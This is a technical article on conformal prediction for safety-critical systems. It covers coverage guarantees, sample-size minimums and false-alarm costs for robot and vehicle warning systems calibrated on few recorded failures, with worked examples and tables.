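# Conditional coverage guarantees in conformal prediction and their sample cost for safety-critical systems

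## What a conformal guarantee promises, and over what it averages

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's single answer, such as a stopping distance or the class of an object in a camera image, into a set of answers. The set contains the true answer with a probability that the user picks in advance, say 95%. The method treats the model as a black box and works with any model, though a bad one yields large sets. It is also distribution-free, meaning the guarantee holds for every possible distribution of the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the earliest form to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik. They trace split conformal prediction, the simpler variant that practitioners mostly use, to Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002.

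A 95% conformal guarantee is an average over all the cases a system may meet and all the calibration sets that might have been collected. A car whose prediction sets contain the truth in 95% of all drives may do far worse in rain. Stronger guarantees exist for the calibration set actually collected or for named conditions such as rain, but they require more labelled examples, and an engineer who has recorded only a few dozen failures of a robot has enough data for few of them.

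### The recipe

X denotes the situation, meaning all the information available when the prediction is due, and Y denotes the outcome that follows. Split conformal prediction has five steps.

1. Train a model f on one part of the data and leave it alone from then on.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly outcome y fits the model's prediction for situation x. Larger means a worse fit. For numerical outcomes the usual first choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
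3. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training, the calibration set, and compute the score of each.
4. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. Here α is the miss rate, the allowed probability that the true outcome falls outside the set, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new situation x, return the prediction set C(x), which contains every outcome y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

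Suppose a model predicts a delivery vehicle's stopping distance from its speed, load and road surface, and engineers set aside nine braking runs for calibration.

| Run | Predicted (m) | Measured (m) | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 14.7 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 0.6 |
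| 8 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 1.0 |

In order, the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.3, 2.1 and 3.2. For a miss rate of 20%, the rank is ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, so the threshold is 2.1 metres. On the next run the model predicts 16.0 metres. The prediction set contains every distance with a score at or below the threshold, which is the interval from 13.9 to 18.1 metres. For a 10% miss rate, the rank is ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the largest of the nine errors, 3.2 metres, and the interval runs from 12.8 to 19.2 metres.

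With this score, the interval has the same width at walking pace and at full speed, because the absolute error doesn't account for how hard a case is. Dividing the error by σ(x), an estimate of its typical size in situation x, makes the intervals wider in difficult situations and narrower in easy ones. Classifiers need a different score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start with one minus the probability that the model gives to the true class, and the prediction set becomes a list of classes. They also point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. Each set is then a random selection of outcomes, just large enough to contain the truth as often as required, so the usefulness of the sets depends on the model and the score.

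### Why it works

The proof is a short argument about ranks. Put the score of the new example, S(n+1), alongside the n calibration scores, and suppose that no two are equal. The true outcome lies in the prediction set exactly when its score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉. That happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below the new one, or in other words when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1. If the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and therefore

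P(Y ∈ C(X)) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

In the braking example this comes to 8/10, exactly the 80% the engineers asked for. Rounding up can push coverage above the target, but by less than 1/(n+1). If scores tie, the lower bound still holds, but coverage can exceed the target by more than that.

The formula uses n + 1 rather than n because the new example is ranked along with the n calibration scores. With 20 calibration scores and a 10% miss rate, an analyst who took the 90th percentile would use the 18th smallest score and get a coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%. The formula gives the 19th smallest score and a coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. The difference matters with a few dozen scores but hardly matters with 1,000.

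The guarantee requires only that the examples be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, because it holds for independent draws from one distribution and also for draws without replacement from a fixed pool, which depend on one another.

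Exchangeability is still a demanding condition, because it covers the new example as well as the old ones. If all nine braking runs took place on dry roads in July and the tenth takes place on ice, the tenth score is more likely than the others to be the largest, and the 80% guarantee no longer follows. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a subtler failure among their exercises. An analyst has two trained models, keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, and then computes the threshold from that same set. Even if the data are exchangeable, the guarantee no longer holds, because the analyst picked the model that happened to suit those n examples and the new example played no part in the choice, so its score is no longer exchangeable with theirs.

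### The smallest useful calibration set

Suppose the engineers with nine runs want a miss rate of 5%. They need the score with rank ⌈0.95 × 10⌉ = 10, but they have only nine scores. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, so the prediction set contains every possible stopping distance, which makes coverage 100% but the interval useless.

The smallest calibration set that avoids this follows from requiring the rank to be at most n:

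(1−α)(n+1) ≤ n, which rearranges to α(n+1) ≥ 1, or n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A 5% miss rate therefore needs at least 19 examples, a 1% miss rate 99, and a 0.1% miss rate 999. Below these sizes the threshold is infinite because the examples don't contain enough information to set a finite one. If ten scores are exchangeable, for example, the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the largest, and without some assumption about the distribution, nothing limits how far it could exceed the other nine. A better model does not reduce these minimums, because they depend only on α.

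Meeting the minimum ensures a finite threshold but little else. For a 5% miss rate, the threshold is the largest score for any calibration set of 19 to 38 examples, and it drops to the second largest only at 39 (own arithmetic from the rank formula). With 19 to 38 examples, the braking run with the largest score, however unusual, therefore sets the width of every interval the vehicle will use.

### Four kinds of coverage

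The rank argument bounds a probability that averages over three random things: the calibration set, the next situation, and the outcome that follows it. Stronger guarantees hold one of these fixed instead of averaging over it. In the table, D is the calibration set, G is a named group of situations, and η is the confidence failure probability, the allowed chance of drawing a D for which the stated miss rate does not hold.

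| Guarantee | As a probability | Held fixed | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α | Nothing beyond the trained model | Calibration sets, situations, outcomes |
| Calibration-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given D) ≥ 1−α, for all D except a share of probability η | The calibration set | Situations, outcomes |
| Group-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given X ∈ G) ≥ 1−α, for each G on a list | The group | Calibration sets, situations within the group, outcomes |
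| Pointwise conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X) given X = x) ≥ 1−α, for almost every x | The exact situation | Calibration sets, outcomes |

The rank argument guarantees marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the weakness of this guarantee with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients on average but for none of the patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

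Calibration-conditional coverage addresses a different risk, that the one calibration set actually drawn gives too little coverage. If a manufacturer computes a threshold from one calibration set and ships it in every vehicle, the fleet's long-run coverage is fixed and may be above or below 95%. The marginal guarantee constrains only the average coverage over all the calibration sets the manufacturer might have drawn. Coverage varies more from one calibration set to another when the sets are small. Because an unlucky draw is always possible, the calibration-conditional guarantee must allow a probability η that coverage falls below the target.

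Group-conditional coverage would protect the patients under 25, provided someone had specified them as a group in advance. Pointwise coverage would extend that protection to every patient, whatever their age, history and symptoms, but no distribution-free method can achieve it with informative prediction sets when the inputs are continuous.

The guarantees in the last two rows of the table still average over calibration sets. A procedure can cover 95% of rainy drives on average over those sets, yet cover only 85% with the particular set the manufacturer drew. To make a claim about this vehicle in the rain, one has to hold both the calibration set and the weather fixed, and each requires additional calibration data.

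Pointwise coverage implies coverage of every group. Coverage of every group on a list implies marginal coverage if one of those groups contains all situations, but neither of these implications holds in reverse.

### What a 95% average allows in the rain

Take a car that drives in rain 10% of the time, and suppose that its prediction sets contain the true outcome in 98.9% of dry drives and 60% of rainy ones (own arithmetic throughout). The average is

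0.9 × 98.9% + 0.1 × 60% = 89.0% + 6.0% = 95.0%.

Out of 1,000 drives, 900 are dry and 100 are rainy. The car's prediction sets miss the true outcome on about 10 of the dry drives and 40 of the rainy ones. That is about 5% of all drives, so the car meets its 95% guarantee even though its prediction sets are wrong on 40% of rainy drives.

This can happen even when the procedure works correctly. The procedure sets a single threshold from the pooled calibration scores, nine tenths of which come from dry drives. If errors are larger in rain, many more of them exceed that threshold, and above-target coverage on dry roads offsets them in the average. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for the larger group and never for the smaller one, marginal coverage is still 90%.

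How bad can coverage in one context get under a marginal guarantee? Let p be the context share, the fraction of situations that belong to the context. Misses in the rain are some of the misses overall, so

α ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and rain) = p × P(miss given rain),

and dividing by p gives

P(miss given rain) ≤ α/p.

With a 5% miss rate overall and rain in 10% of drives, the miss rate in rain can be as high as 50%. A car reaches this bound if all its misses happen in rain, since full coverage on dry roads and 50% coverage in rain average to 95%. The bound loosens quickly as conditions get rarer. It is 10% for a condition that fills half of all drives, 25% for one that fills a fifth, and 100% for one that fills 5% or less. A car can therefore miss every time in a condition that rare without breaching the marginal guarantee. This is a serious gap because rare conditions are often the ones that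 worry safety engineers most.

The same inequality offers a crude way to protect individual contexts. Barber and colleagues prove that a method with an overall miss rate of α × p has a miss rate of at most α in every context with a share of at least p, including contexts that nobody thought to name. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% in any context that fills at least a tenth of all drives, the engineer runs the ordinary recipe at 0.5%. This raises the minimum calibration set from 19 examples to 199, or to 1,999 for contexts that fill a hundredth of drives (own arithmetic). It also makes the prediction sets much wider in all weather, since every interval is now a 99.5% interval. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this solution trivial because it is more cautious everywhere and need not respond to where prediction is hard.

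### Rain is a context, danger is an outcome

Safety claims are often conditional on the outcome Y, such as whether a situation was dangerous, which is known only later. Rain is part of the situation X, and a sensor can report it before the car computes its prediction set. "The monitor misses at most 5% of the time in rain" is a claim about P(miss given rain), while "the monitor misses at most 5% of dangerous situations" is a claim about P(miss given danger), and neither implies the other.

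Suppose a monitor returns a set of plausible labels for each situation, where the possible labels are "safe" and "dangerous". If 1% of situations are dangerous, a monitor that always returns only "safe" includes the true label 99% of the time. It meets a 5% marginal miss rate but misses every dangerous situation. The bound α/p applies to outcomes as well as contexts, but here it equals 5%/1% = 5, which is vacuous because a miss rate cannot exceed 1.

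The remedy is a separate threshold for each outcome, which gives what Angelopoulos and colleagues call label-conditional coverage. The outcome need not be known in advance, because the method tries each candidate label in turn. It compares the score of "dangerous" only with the scores of calibration examples that turned out dangerous, and the score of "safe" only with the scores of those that turned out safe. It keeps each label that passes its own threshold. If the examples are exchangeable, the miss rate is then at most α among truly dangerous situations and also among truly safe ones.

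Only recorded dangerous examples now count toward the sample size, so ten thousand uneventful drives add nothing to it. With fewer than 19 dangerous examples and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold for "dangerous" is infinite. Every prediction set then includes that label, and a warning system that sounds whenever the set contains "dangerous" will always sound.

A guarantee conditioned on danger still averages over the weather. If a tenth of all dangers arise in rain, a monitor that misses 5% of dangers overall may miss half of those in rain. A guarantee conditioned on rain averages over safe and dangerous drives, so when fewer than 5% of rainy drives are dangerous, a monitor can keep its 5% miss rate in rain and overlook every danger there. To rule out both failures, an engineer has to define the group by context and outcome jointly, as "dangerous and raining". Angelopoulos and colleagues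 prove that the same procedure works for such groups, with a separate threshold for each. The minimum of 1/α − 1 examples then applies to each group separately. If 10% of the drives in a log of 1,000 are rainy and 2% are dangerous, independently of the weather, the expected number that are both is two, while a 5% miss rate requires at least 19.

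## Setting a robot's warning threshold from a few dozen failures

A robot's log contains many uneventful hours and few dangerous situations, and only the dangerous ones help calibrate an alarm that must rarely miss danger. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, concluded that 30 recorded dangerous situations are enough to build a warning system that misses at most 5% of future ones without sounding all the time. They first reported this result in a September 2021 preprint. They used label-conditional conformal prediction, setting a separate threshold for the outcome "dangerous" and taking the scores from a simulator.

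### The alarm rule

The method uses two scores. The true safety score f measures how a situation turned out, for example how close the nearest car came over the next few seconds. The engineer picks a cut-off, and every situation with f below it counts as dangerous. Since f is known only afterwards, the alarm relies on a surrogate safety score g, which a simulator or prediction model can supply in advance. If the model forecasts the paths of other cars, g can be the smallest distance to any of them in the forecast. For a robot gripper, g can be the predicted probability that a grasp will succeed. Low values of g suggest danger, so g works as a nonconformity score for the label "dangerous", with higher values meaning a worse fit to that label.

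The rule has four steps.

1. Keep only those calibration examples that turned out dangerous, and call their number M.
2. Compute g for each of them.
3. When a new situation arises, compute its g and find its rank among all M + 1 scores, counting from the lowest. Break ties at random.
4. Sound the alarm if the rank is at most (1−ε)(M+1), where ε is a setting slightly below the target miss rate α.

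Suppose a car has 30 recorded dangers and a target of 5%. The alarm then stays silent only if the new situation looks safer than all 30 did (own arithmetic). If the largest forecast gap among those 30 was 9 metres, the car warns its driver whenever the forecast gap is 9 metres or less.

Luo and colleagues' Proposition 1 bounds the miss rate of this rule by ε + 1/(M+1). The proof applies the same rank argument to dangerous situations only. If a new dangerous situation is exchangeable with the M recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 ranks. The alarm misses it only if its rank is above (1−ε)(M+1). Fewer than ε(M+1) + 1 ranks are that high, and dividing by M + 1 gives the bound.

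The engineer therefore sets ε = α − 1/(M+1) to reach a target of α. With 30 dangers and a 5% target, ε is 1.8%, and the alarm misses only dangers that fall at the highest of 31 ranks, or 3.2% of dangers (own arithmetic). If M is 1/α − 1 or less, ε is zero or negative and the alarm always sounds. A 5% target requires 20 dangers, one more than the standard recipe's minimum of 19, because this formula rounds a little more cautiously. Luo and colleagues report that about 1.5/α − 1 dangers, or 29 for a 5% target, are enough in practice to keep false alarms low.

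Safe examples never enter the calculation, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how common dangerous situations are in the log. An engineer can seek them out and record far more than ordinary driving would produce, but the recorded situations must still resemble the dangerous ones the robot will meet after deployment. Near misses that a test driver stages in an empty car park are not exchangeable with near misses on a motorway, however many the log contains.

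The guarantee in Proposition 1 is also an average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set of 30 dangers can produce an alarm that misses more than 5% of dangers. Comparing their guarantee with those of classical learning theory, Luo and colleagues also note that theirs limits the chance of each miss but allows misses to be correlated, so several may happen together.

### The price in false alarms

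A useful warning system needs a low false alarm rate as well as a low miss rate, because an alarm that always sounds misses no dangers. The false alarm rate is the share of safe situations in which the alarm sounds. With unlimited data, the false alarm rate at a given miss rate depends on how much the surrogate scores of safe and dangerous situations overlap, but when few dangers have been recorded, even a score that separates the two perfectly cannot prevent false alarms.

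Luo and colleagues' Proposition 2 applies to rules that use only the rank of the new score. If such a rule guarantees a miss rate of α for every distribution, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (M+1)α.

The proof considers rules that use the rank with probability γ and otherwise sound the alarm regardless. Unless a rule always sounds the alarm, it must stay silent for at least one of the M + 1 ranks. A dangerous situation has that rank with probability 1/(M + 1), so the rule misses at least a fraction γ/(M + 1) of dangerous situations. Keeping this miss rate at or below α requires γ ≤ (M + 1)α. With the remaining probability, 1 − γ, the alarm sounds even in safe situations.

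| Recorded dangers (M) | Lowest false alarm rate, 5% miss rate | Lowest false alarm rate, 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 75% | 95% |
| 9 | 50% | 90% |
| 19 | 0% | 80% |
| 49 | 0% | 50% |
| 99 | 0% | 0% |

The figures in this paragraph are my own arithmetic from Proposition 2. With nine dangers and a target of α = 5%, at least half of all safe situations set off the alarm, even if the surrogate score separates safe from dangerous perfectly. From 19 dangers onwards, the bound no longer constrains a 5% target, and the quality of the score determines the false alarm rate. For a 1% target, that point is 99 dangers. The number of dangers needed grows in proportion to 1/α for any rank-based method.

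Proposition 2 does not cover rules that use the sizes of the scores, such as how far the new score lies above the rest, but Luo and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds for them too. A short argument supports the conjecture if the guarantee must hold for every exchangeable sequence (own derivation). Any M recorded dangers and a new situation can be treated as a pool of M + 1 dangers arriving in random order. The new situation comes last with probability 1/(M+1). If the rule is then silent with probability s, its overall probability of missing the last danger is at least s/(M+1). The guarantee limits that probability to α, so s can be at most (M+1)α. The rule treats a safe situation with identical sensor readings the same way, so the alarm sounds for it with probability at least 1 − (M+1)α. The argument does not settle the case where the guarantee must hold only for independent draws.

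### Tests on recorded drives and simulated grasps

Luo and colleagues ran their main driving test on nuScenes, a public dataset of 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Cars in the same scene react to one another, so they drew one trajectory at random from each scene to get examples they could treat as exchangeable. The surrogate score came from Trajectron++, an off-the-shelf model that forecasts the paths of road users. The safety score was a weighted distance in which road users straight ahead count as closer than those to the side. The calibration data contained 50 to 70 dangerous examples, and the results were averaged over 100 random splits.

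The miss rate stayed within the bound of Proposition 1 throughout, and within one or two percentage points of the chosen ε. The false alarm rate was well below 1%. When the researchers deleted safe examples to raise the share of dangerous ones, performance hardly changed, as the theory predicts. Results were similar on a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, with roughly 16,000 scenes and about 50 dangerous calibration examples.

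"Dangerous" in these tests means that another road user came within a chosen distance, a much milder event than a crash. The nuScenes calibration split has 105 scenes, so with one trajectory per scene, between half and two thirds of the examples counted as dangerous (own arithmetic). The corresponding Lyft split should hold about 2,400 scenes, so about 2% of its examples would be dangerous. The tests confirm that the rule works with 50 dangerous examples, but they are less useful for estimating how long a company would have to drive to record 50 events that it would itself call failures.

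For grasping, the researchers used DexNet 4.0, a dataset of attempts to pick up synthetic objects with a two-jawed gripper. The surrogate score was a neural network's predicted probability of success, and a failed pick counted as dangerous. With ε at 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful picks. Raising ε to 10% increased the miss rate to 10% and reduced the false alarm rate to 4%.

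The researchers then tested scores that were one quarter, one half and entirely random noise. The miss rate stayed within its bound each time, but the false alarm rate rose with the share of noise and reached 90 to 95% for pure noise. Pure noise is unrelated to danger, so an alarm that sounds in 95% of dangerous situations also sounds in 95% of safe ones. A manufacturer who reports only the miss rate therefore omits the false alarm rate, which depends on the quality of the simulator and the score.

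### Learning what counts as unsafe from a human observer

Luo and colleagues assume that someone can write down a safety score. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) instead have a person watch the robot, usually in simulation, and stop any run that starts to look unsafe. The final state of each stopped run becomes a calibration example.

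In the simplest version, the alarm sounds when the robot comes within a distance r of any recorded unsafe state. The method measures the distance from each of the N unsafe states to its nearest neighbour among the others, then sets r to the ⌈(1−α)(N+1)⌉-th smallest of these distances. A better version subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms where safe and unsafe states lie close together.

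Using the same examples to build and calibrate a detector would normally break exchangeability. Feldman and colleagues avoid this with full conformal prediction, the older variant that adds the new state to the dataset and rescores every example. Adding a state can only shorten the distances to nearest neighbours, so leaving it out may make r too large but never too small, which errs towards more alarms. The engineer can therefore compute r once in advance. With 25 unsafe states, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%, compared with 1/11, or 9.1%, for a conventional detector that sets aside 10 of the 25 for calibration (own arithmetic).

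The guarantee covers whole runs even though the robot checks for danger at every step. A run counts as a miss only if the alarm is silent at every step, including the last one, where the robot reaches the unsafe state. The probability of a miss is therefore no greater than the probability of silence at the last step, which is at most α. The guarantee does not limit false alarms in safe runs, where every additional check is another opportunity for one.

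In the first experiment, a simulated quadcopter's planner didn't know about four pillars in the room, and the quadcopter crashed in 52% of runs. Feldman and colleagues calibrated the warning system on 25 crashes with a target miss rate of 20%. None of 50 new flights with the system ended in a collision. The second experiment used camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 of them. The team fitted the system to 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The average miss rate stayed below the target for all four ways of compressing the images, though the false alarm rates differed.

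A warning helps only if the robot can act on it, and the guarantee does not cover what happens after the warning. In a simulation with a 10% target, Feldman and colleagues had the quadcopter switch to a backup controller when the alarm sounded and steer towards a flight path that had been safe before. Collisions fell from 52% to 14%. Forbidding the planner to enter the suspect region reduced them only to 32%, because the quadcopter then flew elsewhere and its new crashes clustered near the corners of the obstacles, outside the region identified from the old crashes. The backup controller does not change the quadcopter's behaviour until an alarm sounds, so the dangers it meets still resemble the recorded ones.

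The team also flew a real quadcopter 30 times. Beforehand, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and flagged 52 as failures. To reduce that 52% failure rate to about 5%, the team set the miss rate to 9.6%. The 5% figure is a rule of thumb, because it assumes that nearly all remaining failures come from missed alarms. The modified quadcopter avoided some of the flagged behaviour, such as flying through a ladder. Its warning score occasionally crossed the alarm threshold, which the researchers attributed to differences between simulation and reality.

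### Dangers that the calibration set leaves out

Feldman and colleagues also tested what happens when the mix of dangers changes. They started simulated flights on either side of the room, which led to crashes into different pillars, and calibrated on 25 crashes with a target miss rate of 5%. When all 25 crashes came from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as flights from the other side became more common. When a quarter of the crashes came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix tested, including flights from that side only.

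About six examples of a failure type were thus enough in this simulation, but the theorem's guarantee is much weaker. Under Feldman and colleagues' bound, the miss rate can rise by as much as (2d − d²) × N/(N+1), where d is the total variation distance between the old and new dangers, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the share of crashes on one side rises from a quarter to all of them, d can be as large as 0.75, and the bound then allows a miss rate of 95% (own arithmetic). The good result depended on how these particular crashes lay in space, so an engineer could not have relied on it beforehand.

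Other robot monitors depend on the same assumption. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) bounds the miss rate of a monitor that triggers a fallback controller. The bound adds the total variation distance between the distributions of faults in calibration and deployment to the two terms of Proposition 1. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies a nearest-neighbour score like Feldman and colleagues' to a forecast of the aircraft's state, so that a pilot gets the alarm early enough to abort. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) uses the rank argument to set the threshold for a system that rewords instructions to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and text commands into robot movements. It sets that threshold using only calibration examples in which the rewording did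 harm.

Developers with too few failures can calibrate on successful runs, which are easier to collect, as in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). By the rank argument, this limits false alarms among successful runs, but it doesn't guarantee a miss rate. Calibration runs of either kind must also resemble the runs in deployment. *SAFECAST* (2026), a study of failure detection for vision-language-action models, reports that robots often violate this condition.

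Changes in weather can break this condition too. Even when they don't, Luo and colleagues' guarantee is conditional on danger but not on weather. If a tenth of all dangers occur in rain, an alarm could miss half of those and still meet its 5% target. Luo and colleagues leave a 95% guarantee that holds "regardless of whether it is raining" to future work, and say the method would have to be sample-efficient to be useful in robotics. Research on driving has made little visible progress on this since. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites only one earlier conformal method aimed at adverse driving conditions, and the coverage reported for that method is for all conditions together.

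## What one small calibration set can guarantee

If a manufacturer calibrates an alarm once, on 30 dangerous cases with a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold's true miss rate could be 2% or 12%, and nobody can tell which from the calibration scores. But the size of the calibration set determines how likely each miss rate is, so an engineer can calculate how many examples it takes to trust a single threshold.

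### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Suppose the calibration scores are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability, and future scores come from the same distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that a score is at most t. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, where k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, so the coverage for this calibration set is C = F(q).

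Applying F to a score drawn from its own distribution gives a number spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Because F preserves order, C is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, whatever the shape of the score distribution. It falls below a level c exactly when at least k of those n numbers do, and therefore

P(C < c) = P(at least k successes in n trials, each with probability c).

This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n+1), the marginal coverage from the rank argument, and its variance is

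k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)) ≈ α(1−α)/(n+2).

If scores tie, coverage tends to be higher than this law predicts.

The smallest calibration set that allows a 5% miss rate has 19 examples, and its threshold is the largest score. True coverage C falls below c only if all 19 uniform numbers do, so P(C < c) = c¹⁹. True coverage is below 95% in 38% of calibrations, below 90% in 14% and below 85% in 5% (own arithmetic). The median is 96.4%, so most manufacturers who calibrate this way exceed the coverage they promised, but a minority fall well short. The standard deviation of coverage is 4.8 percentage points with 19 examples, 2.2 with 100 and 0.7 with 1,000.

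Measuring how coverage varies between calibration sets takes a different experiment from measuring average coverage. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe both in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey for control engineers. To measure the average, they draw a fresh calibration set and one new example, check whether the resulting threshold covers the example, and repeat. For a simulated robot with noisy sensors and a 95% target, 500 repetitions gave coverage of 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% with calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000. To measure the spread, they test each threshold on 500 new examples and plot a histogram of the coverage rates. Many robotics papers report only a miss rate averaged over random splits, which checks the marginal guarantee but not the spread.

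### Nineteen, fifty-nine or six hundred examples

Suppose an engineer wants 95% confidence that the installed threshold's miss rate is at most 5%. Then the miss rate limit α and the allowed probability η of exceeding that limit are both 5%.

The most cautious finite threshold is the largest calibration score. With n examples, its coverage falls below 95% with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability is 5.1% for 58 examples and 4.8% for 59, so the engineer needs 59 to keep it below 5%. In general, to keep the probability of coverage below 1−α to at most η, the engineer needs (1−α)ⁿ ≤ η, or roughly n ≥ ln(1/η)/α.

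Hoeffding's inequality gives a much larger number. It bounds how far the average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 can differ from its expected value. For a fixed threshold, the true miss rate exceeds the observed one by γ or more with probability at most exp(−2nγ²). Setting this probability bound equal to η gives γ = √(ln(1/η)/(2n)). Even if the threshold misses none of the calibration examples, γ must be at most α, which requires n ≥ ln(1/η)/(2α²), or 600 examples.

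| Target miss rate | Average over calibration sets | 95% confidence, binomial | 95% confidence, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

All these counts are own arithmetic. They are minimums for a finite threshold, and the two middle columns both use the largest score.

The gap between the last two columns matters for a claim in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Luo and colleagues argue that conformal calibration needs a number of dangers proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the miss rate, while a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which holds with a stated confidence, needs a number proportional to 1/ε². They derive the 1/ε² from Hoeffding's inequality and call that bound the tightest possible up to constants. This is wrong when misses are rare,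 because Hoeffding's inequality also has to hold for events that happen half the time, which fluctuate far more than events that happen one time in twenty. The binomial calculation takes the rarity into account and needs only about ln(1/η)/ε dangers for confidence 1 − η. At 95% confidence, that is about three times as many as the average guarantee needs, and at 99% it is between four and five times as many. Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 dangers without a miss to support a 5% claim at 95% confidence, but the binomial calculation shows that the same run supports a claim of 0.5%.

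Luo and colleagues open their paper with a fixed warning system that catches 30 dangers out of 30. They are right that this does not establish a miss rate below 5%, because a system that misses exactly 5% would catch all 30 about 21% of the time (own arithmetic). They add that tuning a threshold should take at least as many examples as checking a fixed one. By the Beta law it takes the same number. A threshold set at the largest of 59 scores gives coverage below 95% with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is also the probability that a fixed system with a 5% miss rate catches 59 dangers in a row.

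They are also right that the average guarantee needs only exchangeability, while the count of 59 requires the dangerous cases to be independent. Fifty-nine near misses from a handful of drives would not meet that requirement.

### Bounds that do without the exact law

Vovk proved a calibration-conditional bound in 2012. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives an elementary proof of it and adds a sharper bound. Both bounds apply to a threshold set at the (1−α) quantile of the calibration scores. Coverage falls below 1−α−γ only if this threshold lies below the true (1−α−γ) quantile. In that case, at least a fraction 1−α of the calibration scores lie in a region expected to contain at most a fraction 1−α−γ of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−2nγ²), where n is the number of calibration scores.

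Duchi replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which takes the variance into account. With probability at least 1−η, coverage is then at least 1−α−γ, where

γ = 4L/(3n) + √( (4L/(3n))² + 2α(1−α)L/n ) and L = ln(1/η).

For large n, the shortfall γ shrinks in proportion to √(α(1−α)/n). By the central limit theorem, an engineer could not even estimate the coverage of a given threshold more precisely than that.

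With 600 examples, a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence, Vovk's bound guarantees 90% coverage, Duchi's 92% and the exact Beta law 93% (own arithmetic). With 19 examples, Vovk's bound guarantees 67%, Duchi's 50% and the Beta law 85%. The Beta law is therefore the best choice for a single threshold and a small calibration set. The bounds are useful in harder problems, such as setting thresholds for many overlapping groups, where no exact law is available.

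Lindemann and colleagues offer roboticists a similar set of corrections to the quantile. One uses Hoeffding's inequality. Another suits small miss rates and needs about 340 examples to give a finite threshold at a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence (own calculation). A third inverts the Beta distribution numerically. Their survey still uses the marginal guarantee throughout and leaves the corrections as an option for readers.

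These guarantees do not automatically extend to full conformal prediction, which Feldman and colleagues used for their quadcopter alarm. Duchi cites a proof by Bian and Barber that full conformal methods cannot have a calibration-conditional guarantee without further assumptions, so the alarm's guarantee holds only on average.

### The price of confidence in false alarms

With 59 recorded dangers instead of 19, the alarm still stays silent only when a situation looks safer than all of them. The largest of 59 scores is usually larger than the largest of 19, so the alarm sounds more often. On average over calibration sets, it misses 1 danger in 60, or 1.7%, about a third of the 5% the engineer asked for.

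To estimate how many false alarms this adds, we assume that the scores of safe and dangerous situations follow bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart (own calculations throughout). If the engineer knew both curves exactly, a 5% miss rate would mean a 9% false alarm rate. The table gives the median false alarm rate when the engineer has to calibrate, and the number of recorded dangers that the chosen threshold misses.

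| Recorded dangers | Recorded dangers missed | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Median false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 38% | 12% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 23% |
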